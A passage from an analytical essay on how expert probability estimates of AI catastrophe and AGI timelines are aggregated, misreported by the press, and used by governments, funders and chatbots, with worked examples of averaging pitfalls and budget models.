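One number can also be enough for a decision about timing, but it is often not the median year. Suppose two panels both have a median of 2036 for human-level AI, but the first gives a 10% chance that it arrives before 2030 and the second gives 35%. An emergency measure would be worth 100 units if AI arrived before 2030 and nothing if it arrived later. Its expected value is 10 units by the first panel's forecast and 35 by the second's. If the measure cost 20 units, an official who trusted the first panel should reject it and one who trusted the second should accept it.

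This official needs the chance of arrival before 2030, averaged over the experts, which can't be worked out from a median of 2036. The median would be enough for a measure that helps only if AI arrives after 2036, because both panels put that chance at about 50%. A median year is a good basis for decisions that depend on whether AI arrives before or after that year, but few real decisions depend on that.

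Averaging the experts' dates doesn't help. In fields where a few answers are enormous, as in AI surveys, the average of single-number forecasts may never converge. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* shows this with simulated data and finds the same pattern of extreme answers in decades of real expert judgements. Adding experts then makes the average worse, since each new one may give another enormous answer. Larger and more varied panels do help, though, when experts give probabilities.

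### Averaging before the calculation

Many policy models put an expert's figure through a nonlinear formula. Averaging the experts' figures before applying the formula can then give a very different answer from applying it to each figure and averaging the results.

Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 10% a year. Over 50 years, the first figure implies a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the second implies 0.5%. If the experts are equally likely to be right, the overall chance is the average of these, about 48%. But an analyst who averaged the annual risks first would use 5.05% a year and get a chance of 7.5%, less than a sixth as high, from the same two estimates.

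This is an example of Jensen's inequality. The average of a curve's values at several points is higher than its value at the average of those points if the curve bends upwards, and lower if it bends downwards. The two are equal for a straight line, which is why the mean was enough for the safety programme.

Economists faced the same problem in putting a present value on future harm from climate change. The discount rate sets how fast that value falls with time, and small differences in the rate change the value greatly over a century. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, asked economists what rate to use and received 2,160 answers. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, report that the answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with an average of about 4%.

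Suppose only two economists had replied, one with a discount rate of 1% and the other with 7%. £1 in a hundred years is worth about 37 pence today at 1% and less than a tenth of a penny at 7%, which averages to 18 pence. Averaging the rates first gives 4%, at which £1 is worth under 2 pence, so averaging before discounting instead of after changes the answer tenfold. A single rate of 1.7% would give 18 pence. Weitzman averaged the present values instead of the rates and concluded that the effective rate falls over time even if every economist believes in a constant one. Using his method, Freeman and Groom calculate an effective rate of 4% for next year, 2.4% for a century ahead and 1.3% for four centuries ahead. Britain, France, Norway and Denmark now recommend declining rates for public projects.

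But Freeman and Groom argue that the result depends on what the economists thought they were being asked. If they were stating ethical views about what we owe our descendants, surveying more people would not remove their differences. If they were forecasting future interest rates, their errors should partly cancel, and a large survey would give a fairly precise estimate. Even if the 2,160 forecasts contained no more information than those of 12 fully independent forecasters, the rate for four centuries ahead would be 72% of today's rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. Treating the answers as ethical views instead of forecasts triples the estimated damage from a ton of carbon.

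In *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, Gollier (2014) raises the more basic objection that no standard account of social preferences generally supports Weitzman's rule. Economists disagree about whether present values are the right thing to average, not about Jensen's inequality.

The value of investigating AI experts' disagreements similarly depends on how their figures are interpreted. The estimate of 4.6 units is based on the assumption that one expert on the panel is right and the others are wrong. If all ten figures were instead noisy readings of the same evidence, with errors that tended to cancel, the mean would still be the best estimate, but there would be no correct expert to find. The adversarial collaboration traced much of the gap between sceptics and worriers to different views about how the world works, which fits the first interpretation better.

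### A separate analysis for each expert

Averaging each input separately can also mislead when a model has more than one input. Suppose one expert gives a 50% chance of catastrophe and thinks a programme would remove 2% of that risk, while another gives a 2% chance and thinks the programme would remove 50% of it. Both believe it would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 10 units if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units. Averaging the two risks and the two reductions separately gives 26% for each. The programme then appears to be worth 67.6 units, nearly seven times the value implied by either expert's estimates.

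Kantor warns that experts may put their uncertainty in different parts of a formula and still reach much the same conclusion. He suggests asking them directly how much each measure would reduce the risk. In this example, both experts would say one percentage point, and their apparent disagreement would disappear.

The more general remedy is to run the whole analysis once for each expert, which shows decision-makers whether the experts' differences affect their choice. Some deep disagreements make no difference to policy. CCSP cites Keith (1996), *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, in support of this approach. According to the guide, the method of combining experts' distributions also hardly matters if they overlap a good deal. CCSP advises against combining views from schools of thought that have little in common.

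Granger Morgan, the guide's lead author, is firmer in a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. He says analysts should generally display the range of expert judgement instead of combining it, and should "definitely not" combine experts' distributions as input to a non-linear model. When experts rely on very different theories, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. On the ten-expert panel, for instance, nobody gives a figure between 10% and 20%, so 16.4% isn't close to any expert's view.

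Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who study expert judgement, argued that policymaking commonly needs a single representation of an uncertain quantity, though they made exceptions for averages that represent no expert's views and for very non-linear models. Morgan (2015) replies in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple* that decision-makers commonly want a single representation because it makes their lives easier, but that they don't need one. He argues that a mathematical procedure that hides important disagreements lets policymakers avoid facing them.

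Morgan is right that an official should see the separate results, but someone still has to weigh them to reach a decision. The 10-unit safety programme is worth funding on three experts' figures and not worth funding on six, while the expert at 10% is indifferent. An official who followed the majority would reject the programme, although it is worth 6.4 units more than it costs. Calculating a result for each expert and then averaging the results weighs the possible gain of 60 units against the possible losses of less than 10, and avoids the errors that come from averaging the inputs.

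### When the probability itself is in doubt

The argument for using the mean comes from Bayesian decision theory, which treats every kind of uncertainty as a probability and favors the option with the best expected result. On this view, a one-off choice should be the same whether ten experts all say 16.4% or disagree and average 16.4%. Many people feel that the average is less solid when experts disagree and that a careful government should treat it differently. Economists call this preference for known probabilities over unknown ones ambiguity aversion.

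Daniel Ellsberg described the classic example in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people choose the urn with the known mix when offered a prize for drawing red, and choose it again when the same prize is for drawing black. No single probability can explain both choices, because red and black would each need a less than 50% chance in the unknown urn, and the two chances must add up to 100%.

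Bayesians regard ambiguity aversion as a mistake. Howard Raiffa pointed out that someone betting on which colour will be drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of two colours can toss a fair coin to choose the colour, which makes the chance of winning exactly 50% whatever the mix. This argument is less useful for AI, because a government can't toss a coin to decide which outcome will count as the catastrophe. Defenders of ambiguity aversion add that when so little evidence supports the probabilities, it is reasonable to want a policy that would turn out tolerably whichever expert is right.

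Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known formal version in 1989. Under their rule, the decision-maker judges each option by the least favourable probability they take seriously, then chooses the option that does best on that basis. For the safety programme, the least favourable figure is 70%. The expected loss is then 700 units without the programme and 640 with it, including its cost, so an official who follows the rule would fund it and would pay up to 70 units for it. If all ten experts said 16.4%, the same official would pay at most 16.4 units, which is the most a Bayesian would pay in either case.

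The weakness of applying the worst-case rule to a panel of experts is that one person can determine the result. If the expert at 70% left, the most the official would pay would fall to 50 units, and if someone certain of doom joined, it would rise to 100. The other experts' answers would make no difference. The official could limit this by deciding whose views to take seriously, but that is much like choosing weights for a mean, only cruder, because each expert counts either fully or not at all.

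Ambiguity aversion does not always favour doing more about AI, either. Suppose all ten experts agree on a 16.4% risk but disagree about the programme. Nine think it would remove 12% of the risk, and one thinks it would increase the risk by 8%. On average they expect it to remove a tenth of the risk, so a Bayesian would still fund it. An official who follows the worst-case rule would reject it, because if the lone expert is right, the government would spend 10 units and increase the expected loss by about 13 units.

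## How summary numbers reach the press, governments and funders

The official in the last examples could see all ten experts' figures. Real officials are more likely to see a single figure in a news report or briefing, after several people have condensed the original results. The figure may change their decision, or they may only quote it to support a decision they had already made. One way to tell is to ask whether they would have decided differently if the figure had been half or twice as large.

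### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years helping to train models there and at OpenAI. He explained why in posts on X, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger also estimated the chance of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

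Coxon was describing what other people thought possible by about 2030, while Hubinger was giving a lower bound on his own probability for a period ending in 2036. Some journalists mixed up the two statements. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and credits Coxon with both, although the summary under the headline attributes each statement correctly. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributes Hubinger's date to Coxon and omits the probability from the headline.

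Because the date was changed, "10% by 2030" may be at least three times Hubinger's real figure for that date, unless by "more than 10%" he meant much more. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 3.3 percentage points would fall before the end of 2029. Hubinger probably puts even less of the risk that early, because he also wrote that the risk from existing models was "low", according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

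Other outlets left out less of what Hubinger said. The headline and summary of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omit the decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) includes the decade and the low current risk but changes "more than 10%" to 10%. Hubinger's wording would fit a belief of 11% or 60%, so reporting it as 10% replaces a minimum with a best guess that he never gave.

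*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) used no number in its headline or summary. It reported instead that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. This may be more useful to an official than a number, since a government can ask a company about a missing plan.

Coverage also differed in how much disagreement it included. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's figure beside three others. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had given a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The list overstates agreement, because Amodei's figure covers a much broader event than Hinton's and nobody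 on the list thinks the risk is small.

Writing for the same outlet that week, Scribner (2026) explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that people mean different things by "doom". Scribner quoted Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% and Yann LeCun's view that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Many people who repeat Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% leave out his warning that anyone who makes such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", but Scribner included it.

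Some insiders avoided giving numbers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what probability to give literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Nobody can misquote "meaningful" as 10% by 2030, but one reader may take it to mean 2% and another 40%.

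Even Shendruk (2026), who called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, got the date wrong. The article quoted Hubinger's post accurately, but a few lines later described it as a more than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

### "Half of AI researchers"

A survey result gradually changed as people repeated it. In early 2023, many were saying that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traced the claim to the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts had contacted 4,271 people with papers at two machine learning conferences, and 738 had replied. Of these, 162 answered a question about the chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 81 of them put it at 10% or more.

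Tristan Harris, a campaigner on the effects of technology, used the figure in a popular talk called *The AI Dilemma*. His website mentioned loss of control but omitted disempowerment, and described the respondents as "AI researchers" in general. The physicist Max Tegmark, writing in Time, omitted both. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, writing in the New York Times, referred to more than 700 top academics, which is roughly how many people answered any part of the survey. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* counted three mentions of the statistic in Harris's talk and called the statistic false.

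The campaigners had also chosen the version of the question that got higher answers. Another 149 respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause the same outcome in any way, and their median answer was 5%.

Sundin's correction wrongly reports a response rate of 4% by dividing 162 by 4,271, as if most respondents had skipped the question. AI Impacts shows each version of a question to a random share of respondents, so most of the 738 never saw this one, and the response rate was still 17%. The smaller group makes the result less precise, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, but not less representative.

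The claim was also closer to the truth than "false" suggests. In the 2022 survey, 559 people answered a separate question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, and nearly half of them gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* In the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Harris could have said "between a third and a half of those who replied" with nearly the same effect.

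Someone who wanted to reassure people could have cited the same survey. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance to extremely good outcomes and a 26% chance to outcomes that were good on balance. Sundin adds these to produce a mock headline, "AI researchers: 50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise".

Reporters made smaller errors with the 2023 results. In the survey, 57.8% of researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of 5% or more, including some who said 50%, but Semafor wrote that a majority thought there was a 5% chance of an existential threat. Roughly half of the optimists gave a bad outcome at least a 5% chance, which Gizmodo reported as a "non-zero" chance. AI Impacts had already warned against another misreading, that "a median of 5%" means "5% of researchers expect disaster".

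### Which date scholars repeat

Scholars are selective too. Adamczewski found that six of the seven articles that gave a date from the 2023 survey gave only the date for tasks (2047), and none gave only the date for occupations (2116). If each of the six had picked a date by tossing a coin, the chance of all six picking the earlier one would have been 1 in 64.

Writers may quote the date for tasks without wanting an alarming number, since the survey paper's abstract gives it first and "every task" sounds more like the usual idea of human-level AI. AI Impacts had also set an example when *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) announced that wave's results with a forecast of 37 years for tasks. The same sentence added that the figure "biasedly" left out the question about occupations, which had produced much later dates in 2016, but anyone who copied only the 37 years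 omitted that warning.

Eleven of the 20 articles that Adamczewski checked gave no figure from the survey, including one about how well the American federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. Most of these 11 seem to have used the survey as general evidence that experts take the subject seriously. The choice between 2047 and 2116 would have made no difference to that use, but it would matter a great deal in an economic model that took the date as an input.

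### Officials and a draft treaty

Clear cases of a p(doom) changing a government's decision are hard to find. Axios reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Hubinger's post may have increased attendance at the briefing. But Sanders had already proposed the ban, and it seems very unlikely that he would have withdrawn it if Hubinger had said 5%.

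Officials also differ over what a given number means. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, once called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite her remark in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. Khan's 15% is higher than the minimum in Hubinger's post, which caused a public panic. Axios suggests that inside AI companies 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while the public compares it with the risk of boarding a plane. An official who doesn't ask which meaning the speaker intends may overreact or fail to react.

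Campaigners use the numbers more directly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty to stop anyone building superintelligence until it can be done safely. They open by writing that many experts see "around a 10% chance" of AI causing human extinction. Two pages later they write, "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable."

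The evidence they cite is mostly about outcomes other than extinction. They report that 38% of respondents to the 2023 survey put at least 10% on "extremely bad" outcomes, on the assumption that machines can outperform people at every task. The other 62% gave less than 10%. They also quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei's 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. These figures don't establish that the people cited put extinction near 10%, though many of them may well do so.

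Scher and colleagues want a treaty because they think developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence, and that misaligned superintelligence would plausibly cause human extinction. They offer the 10% figure as one that less worried readers might accept, and argue that even this risk would be far too high. They point out that governments already impose strict safeguards against dangers hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. By that reasoning, a risk of 0.1% would also call for strict safeguards, so the argument holds even if 10% is a large overestimate.

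The 10% estimate doesn't show that this treaty is the right safeguard. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than developers used for some of the leading models of 2025. It would also forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 advanced AI chips outside monitored facilities. Neither limit comes from the 10%. Scher and colleagues set the training limit low because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to be dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. An estimate of the risk without the treaty also doesn't show how much the treaty would reduce that risk.

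### Funders who put a price on changing their minds

Philanthropic funders have been much more explicit about using probabilities. In 2022 the Future Fund published its own estimates and offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved one of them to a stated threshold.

| What the fund estimated | Its estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AGI causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's future, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
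| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The fund's estimates in the table imply a probability of AGI by 2070 between 20%, its figure for 2043, and 60%, its figure for 2100. Multiplying by 15%, its probability of such a catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, gives a 3% to 9% chance that both happen. The range would be 1.4% to 4.2% at the lower threshold of 7%, and 7% to 21% at the upper threshold of 35%.

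If the fund trusted its 15% estimate, it should have expected to pay the prize for lowering it more often than the prize for raising it, because the drop to 7% was smaller than the rise to 35% and an estimate should equal the average of the estimates its holder expects to have later. If new arguments were certain to move the fund to either 7% or 35%, the chance of ending at 35% would have to be two in seven, since 2/7 × 35% plus 5/7 × 7% is 15%. The same calculation for the fund's estimate of AGI by 2043 also gives a two in seven chance of the upward move.

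When a funder publishes thresholds, critics can see how large a change it would consider important, which they can't learn from a number quoted in a speech. But the prize paid for movement in a summary number, and people can move such a number without anyone learning anything about AI. In "Dissolving AI Risk", the contest entry by Alex Bates, most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the choice of pooling rule. Some readers objected for a different reason. They expected a move from 15% to 7% or 35% to change how much money went to AI compared with other dangers, but not to make the fund abandon AI, and they wanted prizes for solutions instead.

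The range between the thresholds was also narrow compared with the disagreement among people already advising funders. That year, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on timelines at Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, had a median forecast of about 2040. Unless Cotra and the Future Fund meant very different things by AGI, Cotra's probability of AGI by 2043 was above 50%, higher than the fund's upper threshold.

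The fund collapsed that November along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had paid for it, so nobody found out what it would have done with a new number. Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest, offering $225,000 for six essays that might influence its views on AI timelines and AI risk. One of the two questions was again the probability of AGI by 2043. Timing matters to a funder because a programme that trains young researchers may take ten years to produce its first results, which is too late if AGI arrives in five.

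When it announced the winners, Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". One winning essay argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years. Open Philanthropy therefore rewarded evidence that its own estimates might be too high or its dates too early.

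In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy had also recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. This is probably the clearest case where disagreement over such numbers coincided with a decision to spend money, in this case on finding out more. But awarding a prize to a challenge doesn't mean that the challenge succeeded. To show that the tournament changed a decision, Open Philanthropy would have to name a grant that it made, refused or resized because superforecasters had put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%.

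### When people ask a chatbot

Officials and journalists can now get a figure by asking a language model, and different models give similar answers. Kauk tested 241 models in November 2026, and their median answer to ESPAI's main extinction question was 10%. Human researchers' answers to the same question had a standard deviation five times that of the models' answers.

Chatbots may give similar estimates of AI risk partly because developers train them on much of the same text, including published polls and famous people's estimates. A legislator's assistant who asks three chatbots and gets 8%, 10% and 12% might reasonably mistake these for independent opinions, like the same diagnosis from three doctors. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, which supports the warning that the models' apparent consensus may not exist among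 people.

The models are not simply repeating the survey, since their answers would then probably be near its median of 5% or its mean of 16.2%. They could be combining many published figures, and their makers may also have trained them to avoid extreme answers. About 88% of their answers named loss of control as the most likely cause, and 10% is also the researchers' median for the version of the question about losing control.

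More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical cheap model to 13.2% for a typical expensive one. More capable models might assess the danger more accurately, but they might also reflect more of the writing by people worried about AI. Longer reasoning barely changed the main estimate, though it raised the top of the models' ranges by a few points. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone does that, a chatbot's 10% is best treated as a repetition of human opinion rather than an independent estimate.

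### Whether policy should use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep these figures out of policy altogether. They argue that a democratic government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden particular companies and users, though the government could give them no better reason for it than a forecaster's intuition.

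Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even forecasters with good records can't be relied on to estimate extinction risk, because success at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They add that ordinary scoring would hardly ever expose someone who exaggerates rare dangers. For example, one forecaster might always state the true probability of an event, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. The logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability each gave to whatever happened. If they answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

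The number of questions needed depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect their scores in much the same way, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So researchers could test whether someone overestimates the probability of rare events in general. They would still have to assume that a good record on rare storms or bank failures carries over to AI, which is the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that is harder to answer.

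Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind is safer choosing the high end. Published medians may also anchor later forecasts. They acknowledge that some biases push estimates down, but set these aside, arguing that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof.

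AI Impacts replies that policy decisions are bets on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states the guesses. When there is no trustworthy model, it would often prefer the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. It doesn't ask officials to act on the exact figures, and says that more dedicated analysis is often the better response. It also defends using the survey for the more modest purpose of refuting the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which a median of 5% would do about as well as one of 10%.

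Another reply is that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, but vaguer. Defenders of forecasting point to Metaculus, where the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022. Newspapers were publishing confident predictions both ways at the time, and Russia invaded on February 24. The rising figure was useful even though no earlier event closely matched the invasion. But those forecasters had satellite pictures of troops and learned within weeks whether Russia would invade. A change in p(doom) is harder to interpret because it may reflect new evidence about AI or only a change of mood.

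The first reader to comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can estimate the risk, but also that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. If the first claim is right, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of the second. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader accepts this and asks that the policies also do some good if the risk is high. This seems a fair amendment, though a demanding one, since a measure modest enough to be worthwhile when the risk is one in a million may be far too weak when it is 10%.

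A different reader supported the essay by arguing that if astronomers were certain we could deflect any asteroid, the probability of one killing us would be almost zero, even though someone would still need to deflect them. We can at least calculate the risk from an asteroid if people do nothing, but AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies already do some safety work to make their products usable. A p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to decisions if it comes with no stated assumption about what people will do.

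Much of the remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict AI, because restrictions limit freedom. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering others without their consent would put it on the companies, much as regulators expect manufacturers to show that an aircraft or a drug is safe before selling it. On that view, a government wouldn't need to know whether the risk was 1% or 10% before requiring a company to show that it was small.

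## How biased estimates shift resources and change the risk

A wrong estimate of AI risk does no harm until somebody acts on it. It can then move money and staff to less effective measures, or change how carefully AI developers behave, for example if they cut corners because they think a rival is about to win. There is some evidence that people's estimates correlate with their priorities. But almost everything we know about how spending affects safety and how short timelines affect racing comes from models.

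### Splitting a budget between early and late AI

Suppose a funder has 100 units to divide between measures that help if advanced AI arrives early, such as emergency plans, and measures that help if it arrives late, such as training young researchers. The chance of early arrival is q, and the funder spends x units on the early measures. If the value of each kind of measure grows with the square root of the spending, the expected value is

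V = q√x + (1 − q)√(100 − x).

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since spending four times as much only doubles the value. The best choice is x = 100q² ÷ (q² + (1 − q)²), which is an even split if q is 0.5. A funder who is wrong about q will choose a different split, and the table shows how much value they lose when the true q is 0.5.

| Funder's belief about q | Units for early measures | Share of achievable value lost |
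|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 31 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 16 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 22% |

Small errors cause little loss because, close to the best split, a unit does about as much good on one side as the other. Further away, the funder moves units from where they would do a lot of good to where they do little. Doubling the error from 10 to 20 percentage points therefore more than triples the loss.

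The 14% is an average of two very different outcomes. The funder who estimated 0.2 gets 66% less value than an even split would have given if AI comes early, and 37% more if it comes late.

The result also depends on diminishing returns. If every unit of spending did as much good as the one before, the best plan would be to spend everything on the likelier case, and an error would matter only if it put the funder's estimate on the opposite side of 0.5 from the true q. If the true q were 0.6, a funder who believed 0.9 would lose nothing, while one who believed 0.4 would lose a third of the achievable value.

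*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) found a similar pattern with a much more detailed model, in which a funder decides how quickly to spend money on reducing AI risk. Cook compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. A funder gained almost nothing by revising its plans after its confidence in either timeline changed by less than ten percentage points. A funder who had been nearly certain of the medium timeline and switched to the short one gained about 40%, while the opposite switch gained about 20%.

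A 40% gain means the old plan gave up about 29% of what the funder could have achieved. But which mistake is worse depends on the assumptions. When Cook assumed that making AI safe would be hard, the largest gains went to funders who had been wrongly confident in short timelines. Cook guessed most of the model's inputs, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the percentages.

### Inflating one risk or all of them

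Funders also have to compare AI with other dangers. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 4% and the chance of a catastrophic pandemic is 2%. One programme removes a tenth of the AI risk for 10 units of funding, and another removes a tenth of the pandemic risk for 4 units. The AI programme removes 0.04 percentage points per unit and the pandemic programme removes 0.05, so the pandemic programme is better value.

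If the funder's estimates of both risks are double what they should be, the figures become 0.08 for the AI programme and 0.10 for the pandemic programme, and the pandemic programme still comes first. If only the AI estimate is doubled, the figures are 0.08 and 0.05, and the funder picks the wrong programme. This is why Kantor would tolerate inflated estimates only if all of them were inflated equally.

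Some of the bias in estimates of AI risk may well affect estimates of other risks too. People in the XPT who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If they were simply too pessimistic about everything, their ranking of the risks could still be right. But a funder who took the AI figure from worried AI researchers and the pandemic figure from cautious epidemiologists couldn't rely on this, because the two groups' biases might differ.

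Even an error shared by all the risk estimates affects the total safety budget. Doubling every estimate makes all the safety programmes look twice as valuable compared with schools or hospitals, so a government might divide the money sensibly among the programmes but spend too much on safety overall.

### What AI safety leaders would fund

The February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders gives some evidence of how estimates relate to priorities. The respondents were attending a summit on existential risk and had agreed to share their answers. Their median p(doom) for this century was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

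The leaders' date is 83 years earlier than the 2116 date from ESPAI's 2023 question about every occupation. ESPAI's question used a somewhat higher bar, and the leaders answered more than two years later, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

The leaders also rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14 on average. Almost all of this slight lean towards less effort came from people whose median year for AGI was after 2032, while those with earlier dates leaned towards more. Preventing people from using AI to seize power scored highest, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on it.

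The group saw a 25% chance of catastrophe but didn't want more spent on misaligned AI. These views can be consistent because the question was about the next unit of effort, and a very large danger can still have plenty of people working on it compared with other dangers. A funder who knew only the 25% figure could easily have guessed the group's priorities wrong.

Leaders who gave earlier dates also tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and both answers may reflect a more general view of AI. So the survey doesn't show that short timelines cause people to favour work on misaligned AI. It also doesn't show that anyone moved money.

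One critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people who shared views common in effective altruism. The organisers had also circulated memos that recommended more work on human power grabs, then polled the attendees and described the results as the opinions of leaders in the field. The critic guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the event selected for certain views, but replied that attendees' votes had largely decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. Another critic was more concerned about whether the strongest opponents of the consensus, such as leading campaigners for a pause in AI development, had attended.

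The question's wording is also ambiguous. Respondents who assumed a fixed budget had to mark some causes down to mark others up, while those who assumed a growing one could vote for more for every cause. An average of −0.14 is small enough that this confusion alone could have produced it.

### From a probability to a budget

Economists have tried to calculate how much spending a given risk justifies. In Jones's model, society spends a share of its income on safety for ten years and then faces a single risk of extinction. In the main version, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

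| Risk with no spending | Best spending per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% of GDP | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | 1.20% |

Optimal spending is most sensitive to the risk estimate when the risk is small. Solving the model's equation shows that spending is not worthwhile below a risk of about 0.24%. Above that level, optimal spending rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so doubling the risk from 1% to 2% increases it by less than half.

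The choice of experts could therefore decide the policy. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.03% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2050, which would justify no spending in this model. The median AI expert gave 1.1%, which would justify spending about 17% of GDP a year if the danger came after 10 years, or about 11% if it came after 20.

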